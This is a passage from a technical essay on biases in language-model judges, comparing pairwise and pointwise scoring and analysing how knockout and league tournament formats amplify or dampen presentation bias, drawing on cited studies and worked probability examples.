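which means that B's extra bonus has to exceed A's lead in quality. In the example, the lead was 0.6 and the bonus 1.0, so the answers swapped. If the terse answer had a quality of 1.5, its lead would be 1.1 and it would stay ahead, but by only 0.1 in apparent quality, so an evaluator would need more than a thousand verdicts to be confident of the right order.

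Under this condition, a bonus of 1.0 can reverse a pair only if an unbiased judge would pick the better candidate less than 73% of the time. Katoch and colleagues estimated a bonus of 0.41 for GPT-4's own family, which lowers the limit to 60%.

The most direct test so far of how often real rankings go wrong is encouraging. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, used five benchmarks whose questions have known answers. A judge compared pairs of models' answers without seeing the correct one, and the paper compared the Bradley-Terry ranking fitted to those judgments with the ranking by measured accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks.

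The fifth, SimpleQA, consists of factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b itself answers only about 5% of them correctly. As a judge, it put 20% of the SimpleQA pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% when it marked each answer right or wrong separately. Correcting the Bradley-Terry fit for length, formatting and self-preference changed the rankings little.

This is surprising, because in 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness. Remeli and Hardt identified one such cue, which they call echo. It occurs when a model fails to stop after its final answer and starts repeating itself. They added repetitions to otherwise clean answers and asked OpenAI's o3 to judge the pairs. Adding repetitions to the first answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%, and adding them to the second answer raised the first one's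 chance to 81%. The cue mattered mainly when the answers were both right or both wrong. When exactly one was correct, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although only 108 pairs were of this kind.

The bias involving echo also happened to favor correct answers, since answers with echo were less often correct. If better candidates tend to have more of the feature that a judge rewards, adding cx mostly stretches the scale and reverses few pairs. When Remeli and Hardt fitted a ranking only to comparisons with no difference in correctness, it still put about 84% of the pairs of models in the right order. Presentation is a useful clue as long as accurate models also write tidy answers. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models optimized to win comparisons, and such training could easily break the link between accuracy and tidiness.

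Their result is also limited to tasks with checkable answers, where a judge can rely on more than taste. They removed models whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other, though these pairs are the most exposed to bias. On the one benchmark where they restored these models, the share of misordered pairs rose only from about 7% to 9%. The choice of judge mattered more. Microsoft's phi-4 misordered about 20% of pairs on average, and 42% on SimpleQA, which is not much better than guessing.

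Brocai and Becker tested their argument that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. They simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings became much worse as the errors moved from closely matched pairs to pairs far apart in quality. In their test on texts for schoolchildren, Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order of the texts was swapped. Its ranking still matched the teachers' ranking about as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did, although GPT-5.4-nano kept 78% of its verdicts. A consistent bias on close pairs doesn't average out as noise does, but it moves a candidate past only its near neighbors.

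The order of near neighbors is unimportant when ranking school texts by difficulty, but it matters a great deal when choosing among the best few candidates. Brocai and Becker themselves note that close pairs will count for more on leaderboards of closely matched top models. The usual measures of agreement don't reflect this. Remeli and Hardt point out that theirs treats a mistake at the top of the table the same as one at the bottom.

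A bias that puts few pairs in the wrong order can still distort the top of a ranking. Suppose that the quality of many candidates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.25 units, that half of the candidates are elaborate regardless of quality, and that the judge adds 1.0 unit for elaboration. With unlimited verdicts, only about 11% of all pairs are in the wrong order, which is close to what Remeli and Hardt describe as strong alignment. But if the evaluator keeps the top sixth of the ranking, as in choosing five candidates out of thirty, about 28% of the candidates that belong there are missing. Elaborate candidates take 78% of the places, although they deserve half.

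## The case that comparing two texts side by side amplifies bias

In the most common version of the third view, the judge's bonus for a feature depends on how the evaluator asks the question, whereas the arithmetic so far has used a fixed bonus. A judge might give an elaborate answer a small bonus when scoring it alone and a much larger one when comparing it with a terse answer. The amplification would then happen within a single comparison, before any league or panel combines the verdicts and before a knockout could add to it.

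In the earlier example, the terse answer has quality 1.0 and the elaborate answer has quality 0.4. If elaboration adds 0.3 when the judge scores each answer alone, the elaborate answer scores 0.7 and the terse one stays ahead. If it adds 1.0 in a direct comparison, the elaborate answer reaches 1.4 and wins. An evaluator who averaged many individual scores would therefore rank the two correctly, while one who fitted a Bradley-Terry model to many comparisons would rank the elaborate answer first.

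### Why a comparison might distort

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, explain the idea with a job interview. An interviewer must choose between Alice and Bob for a research engineer post. Bob has stronger technical skills, but Alice speaks more fluently, and her fluency is easy to notice when the two candidates are side by side. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by attending to only part of the information.

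Something similar could happen when a judge compares two answers to the same question. What the answers share gives the judge no reason to prefer either, so it looks for differences. Differences in length, tone and formatting are easy to see, but to notice that one answer ignored part of the instruction, the judge has to check each answer against the task. When it scores an answer alone, it has no second text to distract it from that check.

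This account also predicts that comparison should help when two candidates are equally fluent, because seeing them together gives the judge useful context. It should also help when the better answer tends to look better, as Remeli and Hardt found on their benchmarks.

### Answers that look better than they are

Jeong and colleagues tested both predictions, using 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench for ordinary answers and 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial for misleading ones. In each LLMBar-Adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. In one pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other answer lists self-driving cars, voice assistants and uses in medicine and finance, which is broader but isn't what the user asked for.

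The table gives the percentage of pairs on which three OpenAI judges agreed with people.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Comparison did better on ordinary pairs and worse on misleading ones. Noise can't explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's 36%, which is well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the judge leaned toward the wrong answers.

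The effect shrank quickly as the judges improved. GPT-4o's two-point gap amounts to six pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance. All three models are now old, and a current judge might show no gap on this set, though it might still show one on pairs that are harder to tell apart.

Jeong and colleagues also asked a judge to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before deciding, then read 100 of the explanations that led to wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly named what was wrong with the answer it then chose. They conclude that the judge can identify the flaw, but that comparing the answers keeps it from using that information in its verdict. That is plausible, but a judge that has to list weaknesses will produce some for every answer, so naming the right flaw among several doesn't show that it correctly assessed how serious the flaw was.

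Their remedy, PREPAIR, provides better evidence for the mechanism. The judge first assesses each answer without seeing the other, then compares the two answers using both assessments. This raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. A control version, in which the judge wrote the same kind of separate assessments but could see both answers while doing so, reached only 38% and 69%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from hiding the other answer during assessment, since the control had the same format and also let the judge think before deciding. GPT-4o scored 86% with PREPAIR, with the control, and with neither.

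On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about three percentage points and made little difference to the other two judges in the table. It requires one extra assessment per answer, which adds little work to a large tournament because the evaluator can reuse the assessments. A round-robin of 20 answers takes 190 comparisons but only 20 assessments.

### Adding a distraction

Misleading pairs are a severe test because they are designed to fool judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, started from ordinary MT-Bench answers instead. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more polite and agreeable. The rewrite was supposed to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. The judge then compared the two answers again.

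The judges changed their preferences in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers, and in about 9% when they scored them separately on a scale of 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewrite had nearly the same effect. The four judges were small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and size made no consistent difference. Each comparison combined the results from both orders of the answers, so position bias doesn't explain the gap. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's models, partly because they had a strong position bias that combining both orders couldn't correct.

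Some flips may be correct, because some MT-Bench answers come from weak early chatbots and a rewrite by a stronger model may have made them clearer. But a real improvement should have raised the separate scores too, so it can't by itself explain why the two rates are so far apart.

The effect also appeared in rankings. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated the Elo ratings. These models rose sharply in the ratings based on comparisons and much less in those based on scores. The lowest three models were not the same under both methods, so the two trials weren't identical.

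No one seems to have directly repeated either experiment with text judges from 2026. The Llama and Qwen judges also gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning first. A current reasoning model might check both answers against the instructions before choosing, which is roughly what PREPAIR makes a judge do.

### Hidden or absent?

A strong objection to this is that the judge may have the same preference in both formats but be unable to express it on a coarse scale.

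Tripathi and colleagues' own data can be read as evidence that side-by-side comparison amplifies bias. They built pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in tone or wordiness. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie. When judges scored the answers separately, the scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, but when they compared the answers side by side, they called a tie on only 2% to 7%.

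Suppose a judge thinks the assertive version of an answer is worth 0.1 points more than the less assertive one, but can report only whole numbers. If its impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, the two versions get different scores in one pair out of ten and tie in the other nine. In a direct comparison, the same small preference could decide all ten. We should therefore expect a judge that is slightly biased on every pair to produce many ties when it scores answers separately.

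The harm from the hidden preference depends on how the evaluator uses her scores. If she uses them to pick one of two answers and breaks ties at random, the assertive version wins 55% of the time instead of 100%, because rounding removes most of the bias's effect. If she averages scores over hundreds of questions, the rounding errors cancel and the assertive version ends up 0.1 points ahead, so a leaderboard built from separate scores would still contain the bias.

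Coarse scores hide some real preferences. Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 matched pairs, its scores tied 60% of the time and its comparisons 4% of the time. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favored one answer. The comparisons picked a winner in nearly all of these and were right 78.5% of the time. The coarse scores had therefore lost useful information about quality, and they could just as well have hidden preferences for tone or length. Comparing didn't always help, though. In a stricter test that chose the best of four answers through a full round-robin, comparisons did worse than scores with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

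Judges sometimes declare ties even when comparing two texts side by side. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which examines judgments of whether passages are relevant to a search, four models treated unacceptable passages as equal to the best ones in nearly a third of direct comparisons. They declared more ties as the passages became harder to distinguish.

If scores and comparisons disagreed only because scores are rounded, a finer scale should make them agree. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TrustJudge*. They counted a conflict whenever a judge's scores and its comparison disagreed about a pair, including cases where one gave a tie and the other a winner. They then replaced a five-point scale with a hundred-point one and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Conflicts fell by about a third with Llama-3.1-70B (from 23.3%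 to 14.9%) and by about a fifth with GPT-4o (from 28.0% to 22.6%). Some of the remaining conflicts must be noise, and the study didn't measure bias, so it doesn't show how many of them come from surface features.

The advantage of separate scoring on the misleading pairs is difficult to explain by rounding. For these pairs, Jeong and colleagues also averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Such averages rarely tie exactly, so random tie-breaking can't account for the advantage.

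Tripathi and colleagues got a more telling result from a test in which they knew which answer was better. Each task had three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. One answer obeyed all three rules, and the other broke at least one. With plain wording, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B could generally identify the better answer, whether they compared the two answers or scored each separately. When the worse answer was assertive, accuracy fell sharply in comparisons, especially if that answer had broken only one or two rules, but hardly changed with separate scores.

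Rounding can hide a small bonus, but it doesn't explain this pattern well. When the judge scored the texts separately, it marked down the broken rule by more than the assertive tone could make up. In the side-by-side comparison, the tone often outweighed the same broken rule. The judge seems to have amplified its bias there by giving tone more weight relative to the rules. The ranking experiment also supports this. If separate scoring had only blurred the judge's preferences, it would have blurred quality differences between the models about as much, and the assertive models should still have risen in the ranking.

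This is the best evidence for amplification, but it covers only two judges, one distracting feature and one kind of task. Checking three rules in two long texts is also more work than checking them in one, so the judges may have missed more violations in comparisons. An assertive tone could then decide the verdict even if the judges gave it no more weight than they did when scoring a single text.

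### Louder speech and silent scores

The closest thing to a repeat with a 2026 model is a study of speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that judge the quality of recordings, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five of the six could compare two recordings. Audio suits this question because an experimenter can change a recording's volume without changing anything else.

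When Huo and colleagues raised a recording's volume by 6 decibels, all five judges preferred the louder version, which won 54% to 62% of comparisons with ties counted as half. Scores given to each version separately mostly did not show this preference. One judge, SQ-LLM, preferred the louder version 59% of the time but gave both versions the same average score on its five-point scale, which fits the rounding explanation well.

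Rounding explains Gemini 3.1 Pro's results less well. The model had the strongest preference for loudness in comparisons, at 62%, but gave louder recordings slightly lower scores on a ten-point scale, by 0.19 points on average. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so noise could have produced it. Still, rounding alone would make a preference for loudness look smaller but wouldn't reverse it.

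The contrast between comparisons and scores was bigger for silence. Huo and colleagues added one second of silence to both ends of 80 recordings. In comparisons, a judge called UniSRM chose the padded version only 7% of the time, but it gave both versions the same score in 86% of cases. If rounding were hiding a dislike of silence, the other 14% should have lost points on balance, but the average score across all the recordings rose by 0.01 points. With so few recordings, a penalty of up to roughly 0.07 points could have gone unnoticed. The coarse scale therefore remains a possible explanation, but only if the dislike was very slight and comparison turned it into a near-unanimous preference.

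Not all of these preferences are machine errors, since human listeners also chose the louder recordings 61% of the time, although louder wasn't better by any standard the experiment measured. People and models differed more clearly over wording. When two sentences had the same meaning, the model judges chose the recording of the fuller one 71% of the time, compared with 55% for people. Padding the shorter sentence with silence, or repeating it, didn't produce the same preference, so duration wasn't the cause. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length only reduced its preference for the fuller sentence from 70.1% to 69.5%.

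Comparison did not always make bias worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave recordings padded with silence about half a point more when it scored them alone, but showed no clear preference for them in comparisons. UniSRM scored angry speech lower than neutral speech, but that penalty also disappeared when it compared the two directly.

### Biases that only scoring has

Those exceptions fit a wider pattern, since a judge's severity also affects separate scores but not comparisons. Similarly, in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges' separate scores shifted considerably with the language of the answers, while their accuracy in choosing between two answers stayed high and mostly changed little across languages. Both answers in a pair share a language, so a bonus for that language doesn't favor either one.

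Scoring answers separately also has a position bias. A scoring guide typically lists the possible scores with a description of each, and the judge picks one. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled these lists for six judges, including two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. Some judges picked the first option too often and others the last. On one set of news summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31% of the time and the first 12% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose each 20% of the time. Changing only the order of the list changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. An evaluator who gives up comparisons to avoid presentation bias therefore still needs to randomize the order of the scores.

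Soumik found that some judges reward length while others penalize it, so side-by-side comparison could exaggerate a preference for longer or shorter answers, depending on the judge.

### Winners among near-equals

If a comparison exaggerates small differences, it should do the most damage when two answers are about equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied such cases on 29 tasks, with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges. Each task had two strong answers, which scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. The judges compared each pair 50 times, in random order, and scored each answer 50 times.

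The two answers' scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still usually picked a winner when they could have declared a tie. Yagubyan concludes that comparison amplifies quality differences that don't exist.

The data support a weaker claim. About 14% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority for that pair, and on one reasoning task 56% did. Verdicts this unstable come from noise, or from position bias when the order of the answers changed, and neither favors an answer for its style. The pairs that matter for amplification are those where a judge chose the same answer all 50 times, which happened on 28% of tasks for one judge and 34% for the other. The judge had a definite preference in those pairs, but it could have been for quality rather than style.

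The scores don't rule that out. Yagubyan tested whether one set of answers scored higher than the other across all the tasks. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in such a test, so it can't show that the judge saw no difference on a particular task. Individual scores varied by about 0.6 points between readings, so after 50 readings of each answer, the uncertainty in the gap between them is only about 0.12 points. A gap of 0.36 on one task would be three times that, so it would probably be real. Both answers also scored close to the maximum, so their scores had little room to differ.

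### Better order or better placement?

Huang and Zhou found that comparing papers did not produce a better overall ranking than scoring them one at a time, whatever its effect on individual biases. They had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 conference submissions from the abstracts, once by scoring each paper from 1 to 10 and once by comparing papers and calculating Elo ratings. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation, was 0.42 for the scores and 0.41 for the Elo ratings.

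The two methods gave very different results when the task was to accept or reject papers. Of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, direct scoring put only 4% below 6, while the Elo ratings put 66% there. GPT-4o-mini had directly scored 97% of the papers between 6 and 8, but Huang and Zhou had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the whole scale from 1 to 10. Some papers therefore had to get low ratings whatever the model thought of them, so the gap doesn't show that comparing papers makes the model more discerning.

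To separate order from placement, they repeated the exercise on all 11,513 scored submissions to the conference and had each method reject the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores would have. Direct scoring then agreed with the reviewers slightly more than Elo did, with a kappa of 0.11 against 0.08, and needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. Both values are low, and rejecting every paper would have been right more often than either method.

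Direct scoring achieved this despite its coarse scale, which gave 87 of the 232 papers in the smaller sample the same top score. Averaging five scores per paper, which takes as much work as the Elo comparisons did, raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.48. Repeated scoring can apparently recover much of the detail lost to rounding, along with any bias the rounding had hidden, so an evaluator who wants fewer ties doesn't have to switch to comparisons.

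These results don't measure presentation bias, and they come from one small, older model. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same comparisons might also have done better than Elo. Still, the results weaken the common argument that the risk of amplification is worth accepting because comparisons rank candidates better. Landesberg found a clear gain from comparison when choosing between two answers to the same question, so the benefit may depend on how alike the candidates are.

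### A test that could settle it

To tell amplification from rounding, an experimenter would need the same judge in both formats, a fine scale for the separate scores, and answers of known quality. The Moon overviews that Xu, Zeng and colleagues built, with their authoritative-sounding extra clauses, would be suitable. The judge could score each overview several times on a hundred-point scale, with the scoring guide shuffled, and then compare pairs in both orders.

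The right measure of the bias is how many true statements the extra clauses are worth to the judge. Suppose that when the judge scores overviews separately, each additional true statement raises the average score by 4 points and the clauses raise it by 2. The clauses are then worth half a true statement. Suppose that when the judge compares overviews side by side, each additional true statement adds 0.8 to the log odds of winning and the clauses add 1.2. The clauses are then worth one and a half true statements, so comparison has tripled the bias.

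The bias can be measured in the same unit in both formats by asking how many true statements the clauses are worth to the judge. If a comparison only makes the judge more decisive, the effects of truth and of the clauses grow by the same factor, and the clauses are still worth half a statement. Noise weakens both effects together, and rounding errors average out over enough overviews of varied quality. If the coarse-scale explanation is right, the clauses should be worth about the same number of true statements in both formats. If side-by-side comparison draws the judge's attention to surface features, they should be worth more in the comparisons than in the scores.

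## Do knockout tournaments magnify bias more than leagues?

Even if a judge's bias is the same size in every comparison, the way an evaluator combines the comparisons could enlarge its effect. A league is safer than a knockout against some biases, but a league with many comparisons does worse against a preference that applies equally to every pair. Knockouts look riskier because the winner of a 64-entry knockout must get through six rounds, and if the judge favors polished answers, they make up a larger share of the remaining entries after each round, whereas a league eliminates nobody and averages over many opponents.

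### Two algorithms and their guarantees

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a knockout format and a league format for problems that have a correct answer.

In the knockout, a model first writes N candidate solutions independently. The algorithm pairs them at random, asks the judge to compare each pair K times and advances the majority winner, breaking ties at random. The proof needs two assumptions. The model must have some chance p_gen of writing a correct solution, however small. The judge must also do better than a coin flip on every pair with exactly one correct solution, picking it with probability at least p_comp > 0.5. The chance of returning a wrong answer is then at most

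$$(1-p_{\text{gen}})^N + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil \, e^{-2K(p_{\text{comp}}-0.5)^2}$$

The first term is the chance that none of the N candidates is correct. The second comes from following one correct candidate up the bracket. That candidate plays at most log₂ N matches (rounded up), and the exponential bounds the chance that a majority of the K verdicts is wrong in each match. If the candidate loses to another correct one, the winner takes its place in the argument. With p_gen = 0.2, p_comp = 0.7, 32 candidates and 100 verdicts per match, the bound is about 0.25%.

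In the league, the judge compares each candidate with K opponents drawn at random from the pool, and the algorithm returns the candidate with the highest average win rate. Here the assumption concerns averages. The model must have some chance p_cs of writing a "correct-and-strong" solution, one whose average win rate against the model's typical output exceeds that of every wrong solution by at least Δ. A correct solution may usually lose to some particular wrong one, provided it makes up for this against other opponents. The chance of a wrong answer is at most

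$$(1-p_{\text{cs}})^N + 2N e^{-K\Delta^2/8} + 2N e^{-(N-1)\Delta^2/8}$$

The second term covers the error from collecting too few verdicts, and the third covers the chance that the pool is an unrepresentative set of opponents. This bound is very loose. If Δ is 0.2, it stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the pool has more than 1,600 candidates, but Chen and colleagues got good results from leagues of 16.

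Neither guarantee covers a judge that usually prefers the wrong answer because it is more polished. The same mathematics shows what happens then.

### Running the knockout backwards

Call a candidate sound if it deserves to win and polished if it is worse but has the feature the judge favors. Suppose a share p of the candidates entering a round are sound, and the judge picks the sound one in a mixed pair with probability q. The winner of a match is sound if both candidates were sound, which has probability p², or if exactly one was and the judge picked it, which has probability 2p(1 − p)q. The share of sound candidates in the next round is therefore

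$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q = p + (2q-1)\,p(1-p)$$

Chen and colleagues use this recursion to prove that if q is above 0.5, adding candidates alone makes a sound winner more likely, even with a fixed number of verdicts per match. In that case 2q − 1 is positive, so the sound share rises every round. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, a sound candidate wins an 8-entry knockout about 65% of the time and a 64-entry one about 77%.

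If q is below 0.5, the same term is negative and the share of sound candidates falls each round. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, it falls from 0.50 to 0.45, 0.40 and then 0.35 over three rounds, so a sound candidate wins an 8-entry knockout about 35% of the time. After six rounds, the figure is about 23%.

The decline is faster with more verdicts per match. When the majority of five independent verdicts decides each match, the sound candidate wins a mixed pair only 32% of the time instead of 40%, and the chance that a sound candidate wins an 8-entry tournament falls to about 24%. The table also shows the limit as the number of verdicts grows, where the polished candidate wins every mixed match and a sound candidate can win the tournament only if every entry is sound.

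| Candidates | Sound winner, one verdict per match | Sound winner, five verdicts per match | Sound winner, unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 41% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 32% | 6% |
| 8 | 35% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 31% | 17% | under 0.01% |
| 64 | 23% | 8% | practically 0% |

The knockout raises the chance of a wrong choice, but the bias stays the same size. In every round, the polished candidate leads by the same 0.41 units of apparent quality, which corresponds to winning 60% of mixed matches.

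### The league does worse on the same judge

In a league of the same candidates, half of a polished candidate's opponents are also polished, and it beats them 50% of the time. It beats the other half, which are sound, 60% of the time. A polished candidate therefore wins 55% of its comparisons on average, and a sound one wins 45%. With enough comparisons, the win rates become accurate enough to rank every polished candidate above every sound one.

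Suppose the pool has four candidates of each kind and the league compares each one with 100 randomly chosen opponents. A sound candidate then wins the league about 1% of the time, compared with about 33% for a knockout with one verdict per match.

The knockout does better here only because it is noisier, with seven verdicts to the league's 800. If the evaluator used 800 verdicts for the knockout, or about 114 per match, a sound candidate would win well under 1% of the time. With unlimited verdicts, the two formats give the same result because both pick a polished candidate whenever there is one.

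The same holds for any bias that acts as a fixed bonus in the Bradley-Terry model. Each candidate then has a single apparent quality, and the candidate with the highest is favored in every match and has the highest average win rate. With enough verdicts, knockouts and leagues therefore pick the same winner, though one format may need more verdicts than the other.

Landesberg's test with four answers per prompt weakly fits this pattern. A full round-robin of six comparisons captured 12.3% of the available gain with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 68.6% with GPT-5. A simulation using four of the six did slightly better, at 14.5% and 73.2%. The differences could be due to chance, since the test used 100 prompts for one judge and 40 for the other, but the two extra comparisons clearly brought no large benefit.

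### Errors confined to particular pairs

Knockouts and leagues do differ when a judge's error depends on which two candidates meet. Chen and colleagues give an example with three possible solutions. A is correct and makes up 20% of the model's output, B is wrong and also makes up 20%, and C is wrong and makes up the other 60%. The judge picks A over C 90% of the time but A over B only 40% of the time, perhaps because B repeats most of A's argument and adds a confident mistake. When B meets C, the judge picks each half the time.

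A's average win rate is

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

The same calculation gives 0.52 for B and 0.42 for C, so a large league reliably picks A. One bad matchup has little effect on A's result when most of its opponents are C.

In a knockout, that one matchup can eliminate A. If the evaluator collects enough verdicts to make each match decisive, B always beats A, so A can win only by avoiding B in every round. Extending the recursion to three kinds of candidate shows that A wins an 8-entry knockout about 36% of the time and a 64-entry one about 6%. With a single verdict per match, A wins about 63% of 64-entry knockouts, but its chances decline in much larger fields because it increasingly has to face B as the C solutions drop out.

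In the reverse example, A is again the only correct solution and the shares are the same, but the judge picks A 60% of the time against either wrong solution, while B beats C 90% of the time. A's average win rate is 0.58 and B's is 0.72, so the league wrongly picks B. In the knockout, A is the favorite in every match against a wrong solution. It wins a 64-entry knockout 44% of the time with one verdict per match and 68% with five, and this figure approaches 100% as the evaluator adds both candidates and verdicts.

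This second pattern is plausible for a language-model judge. Remeli and Hardt found that one surface cue, repeated text after the final answer, mattered mainly when both answers were right or both were wrong. If a judge rewards polish only when it sees no difference in correctness, a polished wrong answer could easily beat other wrong answers. A league counts all of those wins, but in a knockout the polished answer must still beat any correct answer it meets in order to advance.

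Neither format is safer against every bias. Leagues are better when a good candidate has a few opponents that the judge wrongly prefers, and knockouts are better when a bad candidate builds a high average by beating weak opponents. Both formats eventually fail when a bonus applies to every pair.

### The worst case

Some work in theoretical computer science compares formats without assuming that errors are random. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) assumes that a judge is always right when two candidates differ by more than a threshold δ, but may pick either one when they are closer. It then examines how far below the best candidate the winner can be.

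The winner of a round-robin is at most 2δ worse than the best candidate, because a candidate y cannot win if some candidate x is more than 2δ better. Any candidate that y beats is at most δ better than y, so x is more than δ better than that candidate and beats it too. Since x also beats y, x has more wins than y. No deterministic method can guarantee a smaller error.

In a knockout, the value of the best remaining candidate can fall by up to δ in every round. Suppose eight candidates are worth 3, 2, 1 and five zeros, in units of δ. The 3 loses to the 2 in the first round, the 2 loses to the 1 in the second, and the 1 loses to a zero in the final. Each of these pairs differed by no more than the threshold δ, but the winner is three units below the best candidate. With 64 candidates, the gap can reach six units. In a round-robin, the 3 would lose only to the 2 and would finish at or near the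 top.

A fixed bonus doesn't compound over the rounds of a knockout, although this result might suggest that bias does. If a noiseless judge adds at most δ for polish, the winner has the highest apparent quality in the field, so its true quality is at most δ below the best, however many rounds it plays. For the loss to grow each round, the judge has to favor the 2 over the 3, then the 1 over the 2, then a zero over the 1, by a different margin each time. Ajtai and colleagues consider the worst possible pattern of errors, and a real judge's errors may do much less harm.

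The guarantee also doesn't require a full round-robin. Ajtai and colleagues' method runs a small round-robin among about √n candidates, compares the winner with every remaining candidate, drops those that lose to it, and repeats. This takes at most 2n^1.5 comparisons, which for 64 candidates is 1,024, compared with 2,016 for a full round-robin. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (2023) credits Acharya and colleagues with a randomized method that gives the same guarantee with high probability, using a number of comparisons roughly proportional to n.

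Knockouts have an advantage over leagues when judges' errors are mostly random noise. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) proves that a suitably designed knockout finds a nearly best candidate with at most a constant factor more comparisons than the best possible method.

### Errors that survive repetition

Chen and colleagues' bounds assume that the K verdicts on a pair are independent. A model that always gives the same answer for the same pair violates this assumption. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) defines the extreme case, in which each pair has some chance of a wrong verdict, independently of other pairs, and repeating a comparison always gives the same verdict.

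*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) examines what an evaluator can learn when errors persist, so that repeating a comparison gives the same verdict. If repeated verdicts were independent, the evaluator could recover the true order of n candidates with near certainty by running an ordinary sorting method and repeating each comparison a number of times proportional to log n. With persistent errors, nobody can recover the whole order of a large field, because two neighbors in the ranking have only one direct verdict between them, and it may be wrong.

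But the damage is limited. Braverman and Mossel take the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts and prove that, with high probability, candidates are misplaced by only a constant number of places on average. The constant depends on the error rate but not on n, the number of candidates. The worst-placed candidate is off by a number of places proportional to log n. Verdicts on other pairs supply most of the missing information, because a candidate that wrongly beats its neighbor will still lose to most of the candidates well above it.

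This is reassuring for errors specific to one pair, but their model doesn't cover a presentation bias that affects many pairs at once. Their proof requires each verdict to be more likely right than wrong, even given the outcomes of the others. A judge that favors elaborate answers breaks this condition because its mistakes on close mixed pairs all favor the elaborate answer.

Judging each match several times doesn't change a knockout's result if the judge gives the same verdict every time. Suppose a judge is always right on 40% of mixed pairs and always wrong on the other 60%, with no pattern across pairs. The chance that a sound candidate wins an 8-entry knockout then stays at 35% with five repeats per match, whereas independent repeats would cut it to 24%. Persistent errors also prevent repeats from helping when the judge is right on 60% of pairs.

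Chen and colleagues' experiments seem close to this case. They set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.1. With a single model as the judge, raising K above two made little difference, since two verdicts covered both orders of the pair. With a mixture of two models, the benefit stopped at four, which allowed one verdict per model in each order. In their leagues of 16, comparing each candidate with four or five opponents was about as accurate as comparing it with all 15.

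### How much the draw decides

The winner of a knockout also depends on who meets whom, even when the judge's verdicts stay the same. Suppose A beats C and D, B beats A and D, and C beats B and D. If A meets B in the first round, C wins the tournament; if A meets C, B wins; and if A meets D, A wins.

In *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*, Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015) studied how far an organizer who knows every result in advance can control who wins by choosing the draw. In one of their models, stronger players normally win, but each pair has a small chance p of an upset. If p is on the order of ln n / n, where n is the number of players, then with high probability every player, including the weakest, has some draw that makes it the winner. For 64 players, ln n / n is about 6.5%. They also prove that any player with the most wins in a full round-robin has a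 winning draw, although a given knockout may not use that draw.

Such a draw can exist without being likely. With a random draw, the weakest player would still need six upsets in a row. The result matters more if someone can choose the draw. A developer who knows a judge's verdicts could arrange the bracket to favor a particular candidate, and the bracket would look ordinary to anyone who hadn't seen the other verdicts.

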